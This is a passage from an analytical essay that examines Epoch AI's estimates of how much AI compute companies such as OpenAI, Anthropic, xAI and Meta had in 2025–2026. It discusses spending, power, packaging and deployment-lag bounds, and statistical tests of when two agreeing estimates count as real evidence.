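This upper limit may be too low for two reasons. It excludes any chips that xAI rented to serve customers, whose cost belongs under a different heading in the accounts. It also uses spending for the whole year, while the estimate is for December. If xAI's rate of spending doubled during 2024, its annualized spending at the end of the year was 1.39 times the year's total, enough to rent 93,000 H100s at $2 an hour. The limit is still useful because Colossus 1 was much larger, with about 167,000 H100e running. Raising the estimate of rented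 chips from 20,000 to 93,000 raises xAI's total only from 187,000 to 260,000 H100e.

A customer's absence from a company's disclosures can also set an upper limit. US accounting rules require a company to disclose every customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue. CoreWeave didn't list Meta in early 2026, so Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year, as explained in the section on spending. At $1.20 per H100e-hour, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for Meta, that would rent 76,000 H100e. Epoch estimates that Meta's laboratory had 996,000 in all at the end of 2025, so CoreWeave can't have added much.

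This depends on who CoreWeave's two disclosed customers were. The larger one, with 45% of revenue that quarter, also provided 72% in 2025, which points clearly to Microsoft. The other, with 20%, is almost certainly OpenAI, but if it were Meta, Meta's spending with CoreWeave would be $1.6 billion a year. Meta's own accounts give a much looser upper limit. They list about $30 billion of binding commitments for 2026, but these include many things besides cloud computing, and Meta's reported cloud contracts average only $7 billion to $8 billion a year.

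### Nvidia's five largest customers

Nvidia's finance chief said that the top five "cloud providers and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers run the largest data-centre fleets) made up a little over 50% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI takes the five to be Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and puts their combined share at 53%. That averages 10.6% each, so the largest share must be at least 10.6% and the smallest at most 10.6%. If these are also Nvidia's five largest customers overall, no other buyer's share can exceed 10.6% either.

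The individual shares must also add up to the total. Epoch's five shares for most of 2025, given in the section on spending, add up to about 60%. Epoch lowered all five for that quarter to fit the January statement. A proportional cut would take Microsoft from 21% to about 19% and Meta from 13% to just under 12%.

One percentage point of Nvidia's sales in 2025 was roughly 100,000 H100e. If Amazon's share was 15% instead of 9%, the other four companies must have bought about 600,000 H100e less in total. Epoch considers this unlikely because it would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta, given their capex. An error in one company's share causes an opposite error in the others, so the total for the five is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

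For most of 2025, Nvidia reported a share of about 50% for "large cloud service providers", a group that probably includes Oracle but not Meta. An analyst who assumed that it included Meta would underestimate the five companies' combined share by about 13 percentage points, or 1.3 million H100e over a year.

### Packaging and memory

The supply of parts limits how many chips the makers could have produced. An AI chip needs silicon dies made with an advanced process, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging step, which TSMC calls CoWoS, that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates the world supply of each part for 2025 and the amount used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon:

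| Part | Supply for chips produced in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced silicon | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |

Silicon is a very loose limit, because the four designers could have made eight times as many chips before running out of it. Packaging and memory are much tighter limits, since raising everyone's output by more than about 11% would have required more than the world's supply.

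Packaging capacity also limits how many Blackwells Epoch's sales model could have missed. The model counted 2.54 million when Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million. If Blackwells accounted for half of a 90% share of packaging capacity, raising their number by 18% to match Nvidia's figure would bring the share to 98%. The higher count could fit, but with little room to spare unless Epoch has overcounted other chips or underestimated packaging capacity.

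The packaging limit is an estimate. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates between reported figures, which rise from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment, so the relevant year starts and ends about two months before the calendar year. If TSMC added most of its new capacity late in 2025, the true limit was lower. The makers also kept some of the chips. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of its count of chips sold.

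### Chips sold and chips running

A customer can't run a chip before the maker has sold it, so the number sold is a ceiling on the number running. Epoch AI estimates how far below that ceiling the world was at the end of 2025 by assuming that every chip takes the same time to install. With a lag of one quarter, the chips running in December are those sold by the end of September. The table uses Epoch's later estimates for the developers:

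| Deployment lag | H100e running at the end of 2025 | OpenAI's share | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 9% | 18% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 11% | 22% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 15% | 30% |

Each extra month of lag lowers the estimate by about 1.3 million H100e. The lag may also explain why Epoch put global capacity at 20.2 million H100e for March 2026, even though makers had already sold about 20 million by the previous December. If the March figure counts running chips, so does the 32 million extrapolated earlier for September 2026, and makers would have sold about 40 million by then.

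There is little direct evidence on the lag. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. These figures exclude any time the chips first spent with a server assembler. In early 2025, overheating racks also held up many Blackwell chips for months after delivery.

Assuming the same lag for all chips can also give a wrong estimate. Epoch AI gives an example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. The stock of chips sold roughly tripled in 2025, from about 7 million to 20 million H100e. A uniform lag of one year would put only the 7 million in operation, but the true number in this example would be 11 million, since a third of the chips sold in 2025 would also be running.

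### The dispute over powered buildings

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts of facility power. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5, which is about right for an H100 but about 20% too high for a GB200 at a PUE of 1.2. Even with a lower multiplier, the chips needed a lot of new data center construction, and analysts disagree about how much of it was ready.

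As early as March 2024, Patel and colleagues argued that data centres would limit AI more than chips would. They noted that the 3 million GPUs other analysts expected Nvidia to ship that year would need 4.2 gigawatts. Old buildings were of limited use because most rented data centres could supply only about 12 kilowatts per rack, and a GB300 rack needs up to 142 kilowatts.

*The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (Zitron, March 2026) estimated that North American data centres added only about 3 gigawatts of running IT load in 2025. At $30 million of Nvidia equipment per megawatt, that load represents $90 billion of equipment. Zitron put US purchases from Nvidia at about $135 billion, which left about $44 billion uninstalled, and concluded that a quarter's sales now took six months to install. Running all $135 billion of equipment would require 4.5 gigawatts of new load.

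Zitron's 3 gigawatts comes from reports that count different things. The property firm CBRE found about 2.7 gigawatts of additional load that was occupied and earning revenue. Its competitor Avison Young counted 5.4 gigawatts for rented sites alone, but included buildings that were unfinished or empty. He reasonably preferred CBRE's definition, though he acknowledged that CBRE's figure left out some large markets.

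Known fleets set a lower limit on this estimate. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, Rainier had over 0.6 and the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 0.24, which adds up to more than 2.1 gigawatts. If all of that was new load in North America, Zitron's figure leaves less than 0.9 gigawatts for everyone else, including Google, Meta and Microsoft's own services. That seems too little, although some of OpenAI's capacity may have been abroad or in existing buildings. But a higher total wouldn't necessarily mean a smaller backlog of Nvidia chips, because Rainier's power runs Amazon's chips and some of the other new load isn't for AI.

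Zitron also cites the research firm Sightline, which estimated that almost 6 gigawatts of data-centre power came online worldwide in 2025. By his ratios, that would support about 4.6 gigawatts of IT load, while Nvidia's worldwide sales would have needed 6.5. The gap means that either many chips were idle or Sightline missed many data centres.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline misses buildings. Sightline counted only 5 gigawatts under construction out of the 12 due in the United States in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis's satellite-based model, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecasts for North America at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones.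 SemiAnalysis sells access to this model, so outsiders can't easily check it. The argument also concerns buildings due in 2026 and doesn't show where the chips sold in 2025 went.

#### Microsoft's missing gigawatts

Zitron's May 2026 article applies the same doubts to Microsoft, which claimed to have added about 4 gigawatts in two years. He could find only 342 megawatts, at two sites. The sites an outsider can find give only a lower limit, but he treats them almost as a total. CoreWeave alone had 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 and got about two-thirds of its revenue from Microsoft, which suggests it supplied Microsoft with roughly another 570 megawatts.

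The article also contains a conversion error. Where's Your Ed At equates 2.96 gigawatts of IT power with 284,600 H100s, or 10,400 watts each, roughly the power of a server with eight of them. The correct number is about 2 million. By the estimates in the section on spending, Microsoft bought 485,000 Hoppers in 2024 and the equivalent of about 840,000 Blackwells in 2025, which together need about 2.5 gigawatts. That is enough chips to fill most of the capacity Microsoft claims, so the claim is plausible, but the purchases don't show that the chips were running.

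#### How large a backlog?

Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Zitron estimated that chips worth $200 billion to $300 billion were in storage or without power. If that figure includes servers and networking, then at $26 billion per gigawatt it represents about 9 million to 13 million H100e. With 40 million sold, 27 million to 31 million would be running, which implies a lag of one to two quarters between sale and operation. That is within the range Epoch already assumes. If the figure covers chips alone, the lag is one and a half to two and a half quarters. The backlog may therefore be little more than the normal delay in a market that more than doubles every year, rather than evidence of a glut.

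Epoch AI argues that a severe backlog couldn't last, because customers would eventually stop buying chips they can't install. It accepts that they might stockpile for a while to secure supply, as Amazon may be doing. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* describes internal emails, first reported by Business Insider, in which Amazon expected $5 billion of GB300 racks in August 2026 and $3 billion a month after that. Amazon was holding some of them in warehouses because certain sites lacked power. A spokesperson said it was "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will be installed.

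Press reports call such chips "dark GPUs", but Singh's (2026) definition in *Explained* also covers chips that a company can't use fully because of poor system design. A count of dark GPUs could therefore include some that are already running.

The chips in Amazon's warehouses give only a very low lower limit on the number of idle chips worldwide. A complete rack costs about $50,000 per GPU, so $5 billion buys 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to 250,000 H100s. Even if the whole August delivery was in storage, it would be only 2% to 3% of the backlog that Zitron estimated a month later.

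## When agreement between two routes is evidence

OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 based on its power, or 1.64 million based on its cloud bill. Epoch AI calls these results "virtually identical". Whether this agreement is evidence for the 1.74 million figure depends on how Epoch got the 1.64 million figure and how easily two wrong estimates could have matched.

### From OpenAI's bill to 1.64 million

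According to press reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, the run-rate formula from the section on spending also works for the end of 2025, with the 2025 total replacing the first year's. The ratio of the two totals is 2.40, so the run rate is $16.3 billion × 1.50, or about $24.5 billion a year. At that rate, Epoch's median of 1.64 million H100e corresponds to about $1.70 per H100e-hour. That price is sensible for a company with both old and new contracts, since it lies between the $1.95 that Epoch uses for Anthropic in 2024 and the $1.30 to $1.60 in the August 2025 survey.

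Growth may have been faster late in the year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at three times a year, and at that pace the run rate would have been $26.9 billion. The table shows how much the result depends on the price and on the growth rate:

| Price per H100e-hour | H100e at $24.5 billion a year | H100e at $26.9 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 2.15 million | 2.36 million |
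| $1.60 | 1.74 million | 1.92 million |
| $1.70 | 1.64 million | 1.80 million |
| $2.00 | 1.40 million | 1.53 million |
| $2.50 | 1.12 million | 1.23 million |

Epoch's 90% interval for this method, 1.14 million to 2.41 million, covers nearly the same range.

The bill is also uncertain. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts and said the *Financial Times* had verified them. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that the accounts show $19.18 billion of research and development costs, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue.

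If the Microsoft payments and the cost of revenue were all for compute, they would total $18.1 billion, not counting anything OpenAI paid Oracle or CoreWeave for research. That is 11% more than the reported bill of $16.3 billion. But the cost of revenue probably includes other things, and the Microsoft payments may too. So $16.3 billion looks about right, though the accounts don't confirm it. A stock-market filing by OpenAI could settle the question, but Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has ruled out a listing in 2026.

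### Own errors and shared errors

Errors in these estimates mostly multiply, because each step multiplies or divides by something uncertain. Taking logarithms turns them into errors that add up. A small error in the logarithm is roughly a percentage, so 0.1 means about 10%. Each estimate can then be written as:

ln(estimate) = ln(truth) + shared error + own error

Each route has its own error, which doesn't affect the other route. For OpenAI, this error includes mistakes about the watts per server in the power estimate and mistakes about the rental price in the bill. The shared error affects both routes equally. When an analyst subtracts one log estimate from the other, the truth and the shared error cancel, leaving only the difference between the routes' own errors. A comparison can therefore reveal only those errors, however large the shared error is.

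OpenAI's power figure and its cloud bill, for example, probably both leave out the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks including them might add 25% to the total, with 50% as an upper bound. If 25% is right, both estimates are about a fifth too low as measures of all the compute that runs OpenAI's models, even though they are within 6% of each other.

Suppose that both routes have the same total error, with standard deviation σ, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formulas are:

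standard deviation of the difference = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

variance of the average = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

When ρ is 0, the routes share no error. When ρ is 0.8, the shared error is typically twice as large as each route's own error. The table works out both cases for σ = 0.2, or errors of about 20%:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Half of all gaps are smaller than | 21% | 9% |
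| Standard deviation of the average | 0.14 | 0.19 |

When the errors in the two estimates are independent, the estimates often differ by a fifth, but their average is considerably more accurate than either one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the estimates agree much more closely, but averaging them is only 5% more accurate than using a single estimate. An analyst who chose between these pairs by how closely the estimates agree would therefore choose the pair with the less accurate average.

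Adding more routes doesn't remove the error they share. If the errors of *n* routes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which approaches ρσ² as *n* grows. At ρ = 0.8, even an unlimited number of routes would be worth no more than 1.25 independent ones.

### Is a 6% gap surprisingly small?

The published intervals show how far apart the two OpenAI estimates should usually be. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. That gives a standard deviation of 0.17 for the power estimate and 0.23 for the estimate from the bill. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √(0.17² + 0.23²), or about 0.284.

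The actual difference is ln(1.74 ÷ 1.64), or 0.059. Even if both models were right and independent, a gap that small or smaller would arise only about one time in six, and half the time the gap would exceed 21%. The match supports the estimate, but its closeness is partly luck, and a gap of 15% would have supported it almost as well.

If the correlation were 0.8, a gap this small would arise about one time in three. Very close agreement is therefore slightly more likely when two routes share errors than when they don't, though we can't tell from one comparison whether these two do.

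If the routes are independent, weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of 1.70 million, with a 90% interval of 1.36 million to 2.13 million. That interval is about a fifth narrower on a log scale than the one from power alone. The benefit shrinks as the correlation between the routes rises, and at about 0.75 the best weighted average gives the bill no weight. Epoch keeps the power figure rather than combining the two. It considers OpenAI's direct disclosure more robust than a run rate calculated from annual totals, and the two routes agree less well for the end of 2024.

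### Testing what 1.9 gigawatts means

The bill can also help determine whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts are IT power or facility power, which the section on power left open. If they are facility power, the power-based estimate has to be divided by the PUE, which moves it away from the 1.64 million implied by the bill.

A likelihood ratio measures how much this matters. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one reading is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't favour either reading, and a ratio of 10 would favour the first strongly. With the bell-curve errors above:

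likelihood ratio = exp((d₂² − d₁²) ÷ (2 × 0.284²))

Here d₁ is the log difference from the bill's estimate under the IT reading, which is 0.059, and d₂ is the log difference under the facility reading:

| PUE, if the figure is facility power | Power-based estimate | d₂ | Likelihood ratio in favour of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.45 million | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.24 million | 0.28 | 1.6 |
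| 1.6 | 1.09 million | 0.41 | 2.8 |

Averaged over Epoch's whole range of PUEs, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5. That raises a 50% prior probability of IT power to 60%, and Epoch's 90% to 93%.

The ratio is low because the rental price is uncertain. At the middle of its PUE range, the facility reading gives about 1.27 million H100e, which would mean that OpenAI paid $2.20 per H100e-hour. That is above the survey prices, but it isn't absurd for a fleet with some contracts from 2023 and a bill that may include storage and networking. A reliable figure for OpenAI's average price would make this comparison much more informative.

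There is also a risk of counting the cloud bill twice. Epoch gave the facility reading only a 10% chance, partly because just over 1 million H100e seemed surprisingly low, but it doesn't say what it compared that number with. If the comparison was with the cloud bill, the 90% already includes this evidence, and raising it to 93% would be wrong.

### What a match can rule out

In the OpenAI calculation, as in general, agreement between two routes supports an estimate to the extent that the agreement would have been unlikely if the estimate were wrong. How strongly it supports the estimate therefore depends on which error one is checking for.

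Suppose the bill's estimate counts as a match if it is within a factor of 1.2 of 1.74 million, or between 1.45 million and 2.09 million. Given the error in the bill's estimate, a match would occur about 58% of the time if the true number is 1.74 million, but only about 1.2% of the time if it is half that. The likelihood ratio is about 47, so a match is strong evidence against an error that large. If the true number is 1.45 million, a match would still occur 45% of the time. That ratio is only 1.3, so a match is nearly useless for ruling out an error that small.

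The ratio of 47 depends on the errors being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the two figures were bound to match, perhaps because somebody had calculated one from the other. The chance of a match when the true number is half as large then rises from 1.2% to about 11%, and the ratio falls from 47 to less than 6. A small doubt about independence can therefore remove most of the value of a strong test, so checking where the numbers came from is often more useful than refining either estimate.

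CoreWeave's filings provide a more demanding test of the power method. Epoch AI calculates that the company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all of the chips were Hoppers, for which Nvidia's server specification and Epoch's 14% IT overhead give 1,454 watts each, about 1% less. If CoreWeave had meant facility power at a PUE of 1.2, each chip would have had only 1,227 watts of IT power, less than its share of the server's power at full load. CoreWeave's figures can therefore be used to distinguish IT power from facility power, while OpenAI's bill can't.

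The precision is again partly luck, because CoreWeave rounds its totals. CoreWeave may also have calculated its capacity from Nvidia's specifications. But OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, so how CoreWeave quotes power is some evidence of how OpenAI does.

### How figures come to match without being right

The simplest way for two routes to agree without providing independent evidence is to share a source. OpenAI's reported spending and stated power may both ultimately come from OpenAI, so if the company gave investors an inflated account of its size, both figures could be too high. The audited accounts help because an auditor has checked the spending, though not the power. The same problem arises at Colossus, where SpaceX may have calculated the megawatts from its chip count.

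Using the same prices and chip mix in both routes has a similar effect, as the section on spending showed for Nvidia's revenue and a buyer's capex. Even perfect agreement between those two provides no evidence about the chip price.

Wide intervals also overlap easily. The medians of the two OpenAI estimates would have to differ by a factor of 1.9 before their 90% intervals stopped overlapping. If both models were right and independent, a difference that large would occur only about one time in 50. Checking for overlap is therefore a very weak test. A better one is to compare the difference between the medians with the spread expected if both models were right and independent.

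A check with one poorly known input can match almost any estimate. Epoch AI tests its estimate of Google DeepMind's compute against a line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that consists mainly of shared AI research. It infers that spending on AI research in this category was running at $15 billion to $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and that Google's compute costs less than $1 per H100e-hour. Using $1 and assuming that half the money is spent on compute gives 0.9 million to 1.1 million H100e. Assuming a quarter gives about 0.5 million, and three-quarters about 1.5 million. Google doesn't disclose the share, and Epoch's estimate of 1.58 million for DeepMind also includes the chips that serve customers, so it could be consistent with any of these figures. Epoch reasonably describes the evidence as weak and leaves it out of the model.

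Analysts also tend to stop looking for mistakes once the figures match. In the table of rental prices above, any power estimate between 1.0 million and 2.4 million lies within about 12% of some entry in the middle column. Because each of those prices has some argument in its favor, an analyst could try them in turn, stop at the closest result, and report a close match with almost any power estimate. A reader could not tell how many prices the analyst had tried.

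One of Epoch AI's checks on CoreWeave's fleet shows how a match can lead people to stop looking for errors too early. Epoch estimates the fleet at 781,000 H100e. It checks this against the Stargate site in Abilene, for which it gives 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of IT power, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would power 734,000 H100e, only 6% less than the estimate.

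But Abilene uses Blackwells, and by Epoch's figures a megawatt of IT power can run about 1,210 H100e of GB200s, far more than 864. The 590 megawatts are probably facility power, because they are four times the 147 megawatts of facility power per building that Epoch chose for the site and match what 510,000 H100e of GB200s would need at a PUE of 1.4. Using Abilene's IT power instead, the check would give 1.03 million H100e for CoreWeave, about 32% above Epoch's estimate. That result is too high because half of CoreWeave's chips are Hoppers, which provide much less compute per megawatt. The published match seems to depend on two mistakes that cancel, one about the kind of power and one about the kind of chip. Someone would probably have looked for the reason if the check had first given 1.03 million. The estimate of 781,000 may still be right, but this check doesn't support it.

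### Inputs adjusted to fit

Sometimes the adjustment is deliberate and documented. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices partly to allow for server revenue and partly because of the unit count from Nvidia's chief executive. SemiAnalysis had listed an average price of $24,000 for 2024, while Epoch's range centres on $28,200. In the example for Nvidia's fiscal 2025, the lower price would give 3.14 million Hoppers instead of 2.67 million. That change alone would raise Epoch's total through October 2025 from 4.3 million to almost 4.8 million, compared with Nvidia's figure of 4 million.

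The remaining 7.5% gap is therefore a poor measure of how well the model would have predicted the number of Hoppers. The Blackwell count, which came out 15% too low, is a better test because Epoch's documentation doesn't mention any such adjustment to Blackwell prices.

Meta's share of Nvidia's sales is a similar case. Epoch AI raised the estimate from 11% to about 13% to fit the trend in Meta's capex. It calls its whole approach to these shares "an exercise in reconciliation". It chose shares that fit all of Nvidia's statements about its large customers and that keep the Nvidia spending of Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capex. It also added about two percentage points each for Amazon and Google, because the analysts' shares were too low to reach the 50% that Nvidia attributed to large cloud providers. Because Epoch chose the shares to fit the companies'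 capex and Nvidia's totals, their agreement with either is not independent evidence that the shares are correct.

These adjustments are still reasonable. The best estimate of how many Hoppers exist should use the statement by Nvidia's chief executive, since he has better information than any outside analyst. But a figure used to set an input can't also serve as a check on the result. Epoch's notes make it easy to see where figures were used this way for Hopper and Meta, which is more than most published estimates offer.

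An analyst who adjusts a model to fit a reported figure can still use that figure to test the model by recording what the model predicted before the adjustment. Epoch did something close to this for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but it had widened its ranges after seeing Amazon's number. That number falls just inside the revised interval, which is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The original estimate is a better guide to how the method performed.

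### Which inputs the routes share

Before giving a match any weight, an analyst can list the inputs that could move both estimates in the same direction. Every pair in the table also shares the conversion to H100e:

| Routes | Inputs that affect both | Inputs that affect only one |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue and a buyer's capex | The payments themselves, chip price, chip mix | The buyer's share of Nvidia's sales; the share of capex spent on chips |
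| Nvidia's revenue and electric power | Chip mix, deployment lag | Chip price; watts per chip, PUE |
| Capex and electric power | Chip mix, deployment lag | Chip price, share of capex spent on chips; watts per chip, PUE |
| Capex and cloud revenue, for a company that rents out chips | Chip mix, deployment lag | Chip price; rental price, hours rented |
| Cloud bill and electric power, for OpenAI | What counts as OpenAI's compute, possibly the source | Rental price, growth of spending; watts per chip, IT overhead, PUE |
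| Chip count and electric power at one site | Possibly the company's own conversion | Watts per chip, PUE |

The deployment lag appears in several rows because it affects how many of the chips sold are running and which generations they belong to. An analyst who assumes too short a lag will overestimate the fleet from both sales data and power data.

The bill and power estimates for OpenAI are more independent than they might seem, because the chip mix affects the bill much less than it affects power, as the section on that method showed. In the August 2025 survey, an H100 and a GB200 both cost about $1.30 per H100e-hour, while an H200 and a GB300 both cost close to $1.60. A Hopper fleet and a Blackwell fleet could therefore produce similar bills for the same compute, so the bill provides a separate, if imprecise, check on the mix that Epoch assumes.

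### Independence in philosophy and physics

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem under the name of robustness. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), William Wimsatt argued that we have good reason to believe a result when several independent methods lead to it, because they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. He also warned that methods can seem independent when they are not. In his example, a series of mathematical models had all found that natural selection between groups of animals was too weak to matter, but the biologist Michael Wade showed that they shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection. The models agreed because of those assumptions, just as revenue and capex estimates can agree because they share a chip price.

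Elliott Sober's *Independent Evidence About a Common Cause* (1989) helps clarify what "independent" has to mean. Two witnesses to the same event will usually give correlated reports. The event itself explains the correlation, so it is no reason to distrust them. The reports need to be independent given what happened, with neither witness influencing the other. Similarly, a large AI company will have both a large bill and a lot of power, so estimates based on spending and power will be correlated across companies. The ρ in the formulas is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates once the true size of the fleet is fixed.

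In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled instruments that might be unreliable. They found that several favourable results from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than the same results from different instruments, because a run of consistent results makes it more likely that the single instrument works.

If the power method gives the right number of chips at several sites where the count is public, that may support the OpenAI estimate more than another comparison with a rough cloud bill would. Bovens and Hartmann's model assumes that an unreliable instrument gives random results, but an estimation method with a wrong input is usually wrong in the same direction each time, so its results will be consistent whether or not they are right. Repeating the method therefore only helps at sites where someone has counted the chips separately.

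There is also evidence that experts' stated ranges tend to be too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, far more precise values. The errors exceeded the published uncertainties much more often than they should have. In 1941, for instance, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from his by four times the stated uncertainty. Several measurements from the 1930s had agreed on a value that was too low.

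These were careful laboratory experiments, and estimates of AI compute rest on much less evidence. Epoch's record so far includes a Blackwell count outside its stated range and a first Trainium2 estimate that was far too high. If the errors in the two OpenAI estimates are one and a half times as large as the intervals imply, a gap of 6% or less would occur only about one time in nine. The likelihood ratio in favour of IT power at a PUE of 1.4 would also fall, from 1.6 to 1.2.

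### Objections

Cross-checking is useful even though a sceptic can always suggest a shared error, because that error has to be able to explain the particular match. For both OpenAI estimates to be double the true values, a shared error would have to double the company's reported spending as well as its stated power. A mistaken rental price or a wrong PUE can't do that. An exaggeration by OpenAI could in principle, but it would have had to get past the auditors of its accounts. A shared error of 10% or 20% is much easier to imagine, and the match does little to rule one out.

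In practice, nobody knows ρ. Analysts can't infer it from a single pair of estimates, and the true number has later become public in too few cases to measure ρ from experience. They can still do the calculation with a low and a high value and see whether the answer changes. For OpenAI it changes little. The 90% interval narrows to 1.36–2.13 million with no correlation and stays at about 1.25–2.19 million with a high correlation. Most decisions that depend on the number would be the same either way.

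A match with a figure the analyst had already seen can still be a fair test of a model if the analyst would have chosen the same inputs without seeing it. Epoch gives both Nvidia's shipment disclosure and server revenue as reasons for raising its Hopper prices, but it doesn't say how much of the increase each accounts for. If server revenue justified all of it, the Hopper count is a fair test. But if the disclosure was the main reason, the model would have come out close to 4 million whether or not its other inputs were right.

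## When two routes disagree

Power capacity and cloud spending gave nearly the same estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but they give different estimates for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at that date, 74% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI claimed for itself. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. If all four figures are right, OpenAI paid $8.6 billion that year for each gigawatt it had in December, 1.77 times Anthropic's $4.9 billion.

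### From 1.4 gigawatts to 1.19 million H100e

Starting from the memo, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's IT power at 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1.38, and splits it into Trainium2 chips and everything else. Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs can share a group because their fleets provide similar compute per megawatt, about 945 and 1,009 H100e respectively.

Trainium2's share is a judgement. The Project Rainier campus alone had over 600 megawatts, so Epoch thinks Trainium2 plausibly made up more than half of the fleet, and it uses a median of 52%. If the share was half, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had, which is believable for by far the largest outside customer. At the medians, the calculation is:

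| | Trainium2 | Nvidia chips and TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of IT power | 52% | 48% |
| IT power | 718 MW | 662 MW |
| H100e per megawatt | 754 | 977 |
| H100e | 541,000 | 647,000 |

The total is 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty in the power figure. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

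The estimate depends on what OpenAI told its investors about Anthropic, a competitor whose contracts it presumably can't see. OpenAI had a reason to make its own lead look large, which would have pushed the 1.4 gigawatts down. If it understated the figure, Anthropic had even more power and the conflict with its bill is worse. An unintentional overestimate would help explain the gap, and OpenAI could easily have made one if it worked from the same satellite images and announcements as everyone else. In that case, the memo also adds less to the Rainier evidence than it seems to.

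### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, became public on 26 October 2026. It gives compute and infrastructure expenses of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it gives no gigawatt figures or split by type of chip, so it isn't a direct test of the memo. But it can show when the spending grew, which matters because the memo describes December and the bill covers the whole year.

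The spending in each quarter follows from figures that journalists have taken from the prospectus, its earlier draft and its amendment of 2 November:

- Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. Tom's Hardware gives revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute for that quarter, so compute cost about $5.55 billion. That leaves $3.40 billion for the first quarter.
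- Compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were 300% higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). They were therefore $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025, which leaves $0.94 billion for the first.
- CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and growth of 382% in the third quarter. The third quarter therefore cost $9.86 billion in 2026 and $2.05 billion in 2025.
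- The total for 2025 was $7.33 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that nine-month compute costs rose by 329%, which implies $4.38 billion for January to September 2025. The derived figures for the three quarters add up to the same amount. This match tests only the arithmetic, because every figure comes from the same accounts.

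| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | As an annual rate | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | $3.8 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion | 47% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.95 billion | $11.8 billion | 44% |
| Q1 2026 | $3.40 billion | $13.6 billion | 15% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.55 billion | $22.2 billion | 64% |
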